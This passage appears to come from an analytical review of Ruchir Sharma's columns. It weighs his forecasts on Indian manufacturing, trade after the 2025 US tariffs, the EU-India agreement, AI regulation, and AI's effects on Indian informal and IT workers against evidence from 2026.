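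Manufacturing as a whole has hardly responded. Its share of GDP was still around 15 per cent in January 2026, according to *Beyond the "Paracetamol" of PLI* (Shankar, 2026). Shankar, a former head of the government's industrial policy department, wants structural reforms instead of subsidies. *Can India Finally Realize Its Manufacturing Ambitions?* (Piper, 2026), which draws on interviews with 35 executives, policymakers and think-tank researchers, found narrow successes among large manufacturers in electronics and renewable energy, while land, labour and regulation still held back the rest. Sharma's forecast of failure was wrong about phones but has so far been right about manufacturing in general.

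He had changed his mind about phones before most of these results came in. In 2022 he conceded that the scheme might produce a success in mobile handsets. By October 2024, when Advisor Perspectives (2024) reprinted another of his Bloomberg columns, phones were India's largest export to the United States. He credited Apple, which had moved many of its suppliers to India as part of a global strategy, and did not mention the phone subsidies. Both may have contributed, but the export totals don't show how much each did. He also wrote that exports across Indian manufacturing had fallen from nearly 20 per cent of sales in 2012–13 to below 7 per cent.

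In the same column he opposed more tariffs and deeper subsidies, but he wanted officials to help midsized companies find foreign customers and handle the paperwork of trade agreements. He noted that in most countries that grew rich on exports, government and business cooperated closely. Such help is a mild form of industrial policy, and it puts his position closer to that of his critics than it was in 2021.

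### Trade after the US tariffs

When Trump announced tariffs on most of the world in April 2025, Sharma (2025) wrote that they seemed designed to maximise uncertainty and that he expected lasting inflation. He was more hopeful a month later, when India and Britain concluded a trade agreement after three years of negotiations. In a column on NDTV's site, he took this as a sign that countries would keep making deals with or without the United States. He credited Modi's trade ministry and noted that India had given up several old demands, including most of what it wanted on visas. He added that it would be ironic if Trump turned out to be the one who got India to overcome its hesitations about trade.

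By January 2026 he had figures to support this. In ThePrint's *Why Trump’s tariffs failed to dent global trade* (2026), a reprint of his Bloomberg column, he cited an estimate by UNCTAD, the UN's trade agency, that world trade had passed $35 trillion in 2025, up 7 per cent. Services trade had grown by 9 per cent, and it is much harder for a government to stop companies buying cloud computing from abroad than to stop steel at a port. Demand for chips and data-centre equipment was too strong for tariffs to stop. Exporters who lost American customers were finding others, or indirect routes into the US market. He conceded that importers had rushed orders in early 2025 to beat the tariffs, that higher prices had raised the total, and that a slowdown was possible in 2026.

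Many economists expected that slowdown. In October 2025 the World Trade Organization (WTO) forecast that the volume of goods trade would grow by only 0.5 per cent in 2026 as the tariffs took effect, according to Bloomberg's *WTO Sees Full Impact of US Tariffs Hitting Trade Growth in 2026* (2025). Others were more worried about how governments now use tariffs. Kalemli-Özcan (2026), in *Tariffs are more destructive than you think*, pointed out that they are used to coerce allies and create uncertainty. Goldberg (2026), in *America's Permanent Tariff Uncertainty Will Drive Up Costs*, argued that American trade policy now consisted of temporary measures, investigations and bilateral bargains, which would make trade more costly.

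The slowdown did not come. Goods trade volume grew 4.6 per cent in 2025 (eTrade for all, 2026), and by October 2026 the WTO had raised its forecast for the year to 3.9 per cent (Associated Press, *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%*, 2026). The World Bank's *Global trade growth in 2026* projects 4.6 per cent growth in goods and services together, which would leave trade about 3 per cent above its trend since 2010.

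These volumes are better evidence for Sharma than the dollar totals he used. UNCTAD's *Global Trade Update (December 2026)* (2026) forecasts trade of about $41 trillion this year, an 18 per cent rise according to *Global Trade To Grow 18% To Touch $41 trn* (Sangeetha G, 2026). Volumes are growing by under 5 per cent, so most of that rise must come from higher prices. The war between the United States and Iran has made energy more expensive, and UNCTAD's *Global maritime trade set to stall in 2026 amid shipping disruptions* (2026) forecasts no growth in seaborne trade.

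His explanation has proved only partly right. Services trade stalled in the second half of 2026, after the war raised oil prices and disrupted air travel, while goods trade did well. He was right about the demand for AI equipment, which the World Bank calls a major driver of trade. But the export gains went to a few economies, whereas he had expected most countries to find new markets.

Trade might have grown faster without the tariffs, so its growth does not show that they were harmless. Sharma agrees with the critics that the tariffs raise costs in the United States. Both he and Goldberg look too pessimistic about uncertainty so far. The World Bank's index of trade policy uncertainty fell from 100 in April 2025 to 17 in October 2026.

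In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump imposed under an emergency powers law. The administration then opened 76 investigations under Section 301 of the 1974 Trade Act, which allows tariffs against unfair trade practices. Sixteen concerned excess manufacturing capacity and 60 forced labour. In March Sharma called the process "a legal fiction", joked about officials cataloguing forced labour in Norway, and predicted that the investigations would quickly reach the conclusions Trump wanted. In June the administration announced forced-labour tariffs on 60 trading partners, according to Krugman's *Illegal Tariffs, Round 3*. The rates were 10 or 12.5 per cent, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics. Sharma had also urged governments to challenge the tariffs in court and share information, because very few had worked together in 2025.

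Sharma thought India should respond to American pressure by making deals elsewhere. In *PM Modi Has A Shot At History-Making With EU's India Visit* (2026), published on 26 January, he told Modi to sign a free-trade agreement with the European Union "not despite American pressure, but because of it". India faced a 50 per cent US tariff, and he thought the agreement would prove to Trump that India had other options. The two sides concluded it the next day, as Bloomberg reported in *Modi Hails India’s ‘Biggest Trade Deal’ With EU in Trump Rebuff* (2026). Sharma had been asking for this agreement since 2013. In *EU and India close ranks against Trump and Xi* (2026), Gijs attributed the breakthrough to Trump's tariffs and China's export dominance, much as Sharma had half-predicted in May 2025. The agreement still needed the approval of the European Parliament and the Indian cabinet, according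 to GZERO Media's *Why the EU-India trade deal matters* (2026).

It is less clear that the agreement changed how Washington treats India. By March, Sharma was listing India among the countries that had reached deals with Trump, but India was also a target of both sets of Section 301 investigations.

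## Columns on artificial intelligence

Sharma began writing about artificial intelligence (AI) in December 2023, presenting it as a problem for regulators and expecting governments to do too little about it. Two years later he wrote about it as an opportunity for India's workers.

### AI and the regulators

In *2024's defining clash*, a column for Business Standard, Sharma started from the rule that technology changes faster than regulators can respond. Americans, for example, drove cars for more than two decades before they needed licences. He wrote that regulators had learned to live with being behind, but that in AI the gap was getting much wider "where it counts". He predicted that AI would change daily life in 2024, possibly without expert regulators taking any comprehensive approach to it.

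The forecast was wrong about Europe. The European Union's AI Act, which dates from 2024 according to the Indian advisory firm Kubernein Initiative (2025), is comprehensive. It bans some uses of AI, requires risk management for others, and puts obligations on the companies that make general-purpose models. The forecast was more accurate about the United States, where Congress was deadlocked and California's governor vetoed a major AI safety bill, according to GZERO Media's *2024* (2024), though some states made progress. In India, people were still debating whether the country needed new rules when the Carnegie Endowment reviewed the question in November 2024.

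The Indian government answered a year later, in November 2025, with guidelines that proposed no separate AI law (Rajagopalan, 2026, *India's AI Wedding Buffet*). Existing laws on information technology and data protection would cover most risks, and existing regulators, such as those for banking and securities, would handle AI in their own fields. One of the guidelines' stated principles is "innovation over restraint".

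Sharma's explanation covers only part of what happened, because Indian officials were slow but also decided that a broad law would be a mistake. Sinha (2026), in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, describes a similar choice at the international AI summits, which moved from safety and regulation towards innovation. Rajagopalan defends India's choice, arguing that rules written before anyone understands the harm may be unenforceable or do damage. Sharma's own example fits this view quite well, since it would have been hard to write a sensible driving test before many people had driven.

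The Indian government can also move quickly. In February 2026 it issued binding rules on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. Platforms must label such material and have three hours to remove a deepfake after an official order, down from 36. Rajagopalan points out that the rules took effect before the government had its testing benchmarks or incident database working, and that they require detection tools more accurate than any that existed. In this case the government lacked capacity more than speed, which is close to what Sharma had written about ports and passport offices in *Restart*.

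His worry about the widening gap applies even where a law exists. In Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), the columnist Ajay Kumar noted that the EU act mostly classifies systems by how people use them. A customer-service system classified as low-risk could gain new abilities and begin correcting a company's mistakes on its own, and its classification would then be out of date.

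### Why he called India a safe bet

In his main column on AI, *Everywhere All at Once Makes India a Safe AI Bet* (Bloomberg, 3 November 2025), Sharma accepted that India would not become a chipmaking power and that expensive energy and scarce land limited its data centres. He thought India might still be "the biggest, safest bet" in AI because so many Indians would use models built in other countries. He does not appear to have devoted a column to AI since then, or to have written about AI safety or catastrophic risk.

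He took three recent offers as a sign that AI companies agreed. OpenAI was giving Indians a free year of ChatGPT Go, a cheaper paid version of its chatbot. Google was giving 18 months of Gemini Pro to phone company Jio's 505 million subscribers, and Perplexity was offering its Pro version to Airtel's 350 million. Sharma called this "a planetary-scale social experiment". The subscriber numbers are a poor guide to how many people would use AI, because they count everyone the offers could reach and some people subscribe to both networks.

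Sharma argued that India's growth comes from a few high-output sectors, while most people work for themselves or for informal enterprises. Citing the International Labour Organization, he wrote that these people were only half as productive as the average. In his view, every earlier attempt to give young Indians the skills they needed had failed.

Sharma thought large language models might succeed because they "seem to flatten the skill curve", helping beginners most and so narrowing the gap between their work and a competent person's. Someone who has never written code can make a passable website, someone who has never dealt with Indian bureaucracy can fill in an obscure government form, and speakers of Hindi or Marathi can work across languages. He also thought Indians were well suited to tools they can talk to, because many already look for answers in videos before they try text.

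The column, which Advisor Perspectives reprinted in full, cites no study for the claim about skills. Its only real-world evidence is that many Indian accounts on X were posting text in ChatGPT's recognisable style and getting plenty of attention for it. Sharma found this irritating and even depressing, but wrote that "it's working." The posts show that people can use a chatbot to write better than they otherwise would, but not that they have learned anything or that an employer or customer would pay them more. Sharma concluded only that India's underperforming workers could become the world's most important growth story if language models really make it easier to become competent.

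### NITI Aayog's estimates

Sharma distrusted two official estimates of AI's economic benefits. One was that AI could triple the productivity of informal workers in a decade, from $5 to $15 an hour. The other was that widespread adoption would add $500 billion to $600 billion to India's output by 2035. He thought the second figure was "almost certainly exaggerated by the most flattering possible assumptions".

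He attributed both to a single report, but they come from two. The hourly figures are from NITI Aayog's *AI for Inclusive Societal Development*, published in October 2025, which is about India's 490 million informal workers. They are targets rather than forecasts, with a target of $49 an hour for 2047. NITI Aayog lists what would have to happen in the next 10 to 15 years. Hardware would need to become about 80 per cent cheaper within five years, informal workers would need reliable internet and help using it, public and private platforms would have to share data, and the law would have to recognise digital contracts.

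The $15 target is very ambitious. Tripling from $5 an hour in ten years means growth of about 11.6 per cent a year, and NITI Aayog's own "accelerated" path for informal workers' incomes is only about 10 per cent. The starting figure is also odd, because NITI Aayog matches $5 an hour with an income of about $1,800 a year, which would be just 360 hours of work. The two numbers probably measure different things, perhaps output at Indian prices and income at market exchange rates, so it is unclear what is supposed to triple.

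The $500 billion to $600 billion estimate comes from NITI Aayog's September report on AI in industry, *AI for Viksit Bharat* (2025). ("Viksit Bharat", or developed India, is the government's goal for 2047.) The estimate is for faster adoption of AI across industries, according to Free Press Journal's *Increased Adoption Of AI Could Boost India's GDP By USD 500-600 Billion* (2025). AI-led research would add another $280 billion to $475 billion. The report also expects AI to displace many clerical, routine and low-skill jobs, according to Outlook Business' *Increased adoption of AI can add USD 500-600 billion to GDP*. The $500 billion to $600 billion figure is therefore a poor guide to what informal workers would gain, and some of that growth could come at their expense.

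### Mukherjee's case

In the column, Sharma acknowledged an opposing argument by Andy Mukherjee, another Bloomberg columnist, that AI threatens entry-level white-collar jobs in India as much as anywhere else.

In a 2024 column that the Deccan Herald republished, Mukherjee compared India's software industry to its textile industry 300 years ago. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took 50,000 hours in the early 1700s but only 300 by 1795. Cheap yarn was good for weavers at first, because someone had to turn it into cloth. Then power looms arrived, and handloom weavers' real wages collapsed between 1800 and the early 1820s. Mukherjee thought Indian software companies were counting on the first stage to last, with AI models creating new jobs in writing prompts, and were investing very little to prepare for the second.

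He went further in a 2026 column in ThePrint, *To trade coders for Legos, India needs a better deal*. By then AI agents could write their own programs, and he expected clients to stop paying people for routine code. The outsourcing companies might protect their margins by using more AI and fewer staff, but they would no longer employ graduates in large numbers. India was meanwhile offering foreign companies a 20-year tax holiday to run AI models in Indian data centres. He put the export revenue from this at almost $19 billion in 2030, less than a tenth of what software services earn. He wanted the foreign companies to share some of their chips with Indian researchers in return for land and power. He also thought India could train several times as many people to supervise AI as it now has coders, which is surprisingly hopeful given the rest of the column.

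The two men are mostly writing about different people. India has around six million IT workers, about 1 per cent of the workforce, according to The Economist's *India's IT sector is surviving artificial intelligence* (2026). Sharma's hopes are for the hundreds of millions who never had such jobs. AI could easily hurt the IT workers while helping this much larger group.

But the arguments conflict over what a skill is worth. If anyone can make a passable website, people who make such websites for a living will have to charge less. A flatter skill curve therefore helps beginners enter a field but lowers what they earn there. Sharma's argument also depends on beginners remaining useful, while Mukherjee's agents can do the whole job without them. Sharma's argument is stronger for work that requires someone to be present or to know the customer, such as wiring a house or running a shop.

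### Does access become skill?

India is now the second-largest market for both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, according to *AI做多印度，做空印度软件外包*, a 2026 analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Anthropic's chief executive said at a summit in Delhi in February that adoption in India was "even more extreme" than elsewhere, according to Semafor's *New Delhi summit highlights India's AI ambitions*. He also made a point similar to Sharma's: "We can do experiments with hundreds of millions of people."

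The free offers have only begun to expire. *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (Business Today, 2026) reports that the first free years of ChatGPT Go ended on 4 November 2026 and that the plan now renews at 399 rupees a month unless the user cancels. OpenAI has reportedly offered some people who tried to cancel three months at 99 rupees a month (Kanchwala, 2026, *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*). It is too early to know how many will stay. The full price is about $50 a year, nearly 3 per cent of the income NITI Aayog gives for an informal worker, so many of the people Sharma had in mind will probably use the free version. That version should keep improving, because running a model of a given quality is quickly getting cheaper. NITI Aayog cites a 280-fold fall in cost over two years for one level of performance.

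We don't yet know whether this use of AI is making people more skilled. *AI導入でインドの若手雇用に危機、IITマドラス校が白書で警鐘* (Deshmukh, 2026) summarises a white paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras that gives a reason for doubt. Junior staff used to acquire judgement by doing routine work such as checking simple contracts or writing standard code. If AI does this work, they may learn less even if they produce more. According to the white paper, there is little Indian evidence on the quality of jobs.

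Language is another obstacle, particularly for the people Sharma most wanted to reach. The white paper found that AI does worse in Indian languages when a conversation is subtle or the speaker switches between languages, as many Indians do. According to Rajagopalan, the Indian company Sarvam reported in February 2026 that its speech recognition was the best on a test of the ten most widely spoken Indian languages, ahead of Google's and OpenAI's models, but it still got about 19 per cent of words wrong. That error rate is acceptable for many questions but risky for a loan application.

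A more basic problem is that much of informal workers' labour is physical. Nearly half of them work in farming and about a sixth in construction. In NITI Aayog's plan for 2035, a chatbot helps a carpenter with government forms that now cost him a day's income in travel, which is very close to Sharma's example. But in the same plan, a farmer uses soil sensors, small weeding robots and a solar-powered exoskeleton that reduces the strain of harvesting. The tripling of productivity depends on such equipment as well as on language models, and nobody is offering the equipment for free.

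### Jobs and profits in Indian IT

There is much more evidence for IT workers, and it mostly supports Mukherjee on hiring. There were 17 per cent fewer active tech vacancies in June 2026 than a year earlier, and the biggest companies employed 5 to 6 per cent fewer people than in 2023, according to Huxiu's *年轻人不应幻想借AI实现阶层逆袭* (2026), which translates a Financial Times report. At Infosys, the share of staff under 30 fell from 60 per cent in 2021–22 to 51 per cent in 2025–26, according to Kaul's *AI Doesn't Take Toilet Breaks, It Doesn't Spend Money Either* (2026). This is consistent with companies keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer graduates. Some of the decline began before AI could do much of this work, so AI is probably not the only cause.

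The industry itself has not collapsed. Software exports grew by 8.2 per cent in 2025–26, to $221.4 billion, according to central bank figures in *Can India shake off the label of being 'shorted by AI'* (Lan, 2026). Lan reports a net loss of only 1,427 jobs in one recent quarter, in a workforce of six million. Multinationals have also been opening their own technology offices in India, and these now employ 2.36 million people. They are an alternative to the outsourcing companies, but Huxiu describes much of their work as AI and research, which is harder for an average graduate to enter.

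Exports are growing while hiring is weak, so most of the gain is going to someone other than new workers. Who gets it depends partly on the contract. If AI halves the hours a job takes, a client paying by the hour saves the money, but the outsourcing company keeps the saving if the client pays for a finished result. Companies are moving towards contracts tied to results, which already make up 80 per cent of business-services contracts at Tata Consultancy Services. Lan, writing in a Chinese state newspaper, argues that much of the export growth is going to profits and shareholders when it should pay for adapting to AI. Mukherjee made the same complaint about dividends and share buybacks in 2024.

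Sharma says very little about profit in his column. The companies behind the free offers always meant to earn money from them. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would show ads to Indian users of its free and Go versions, according to IANS's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (2026). Sharma's argument can still hold, because people can gain a lot from a service that also makes money for a foreign company. But growth in Indian AI use is not by itself growth in Indian incomes.

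Investors have not treated India as the safe bet he described. Indian IT shares fell by about 21 per cent between the start of 2026 and mid-September, more than twice as much as the wider market. According to *Is India Asia's ultimate 'anti-AI' trade* (Raychaudhuri, 2026), India began to look like a haven when Asia's AI-driven stock boom cooled in the summer, but as a supposed "AI loser" and not as the country that would gain most from using the technology.
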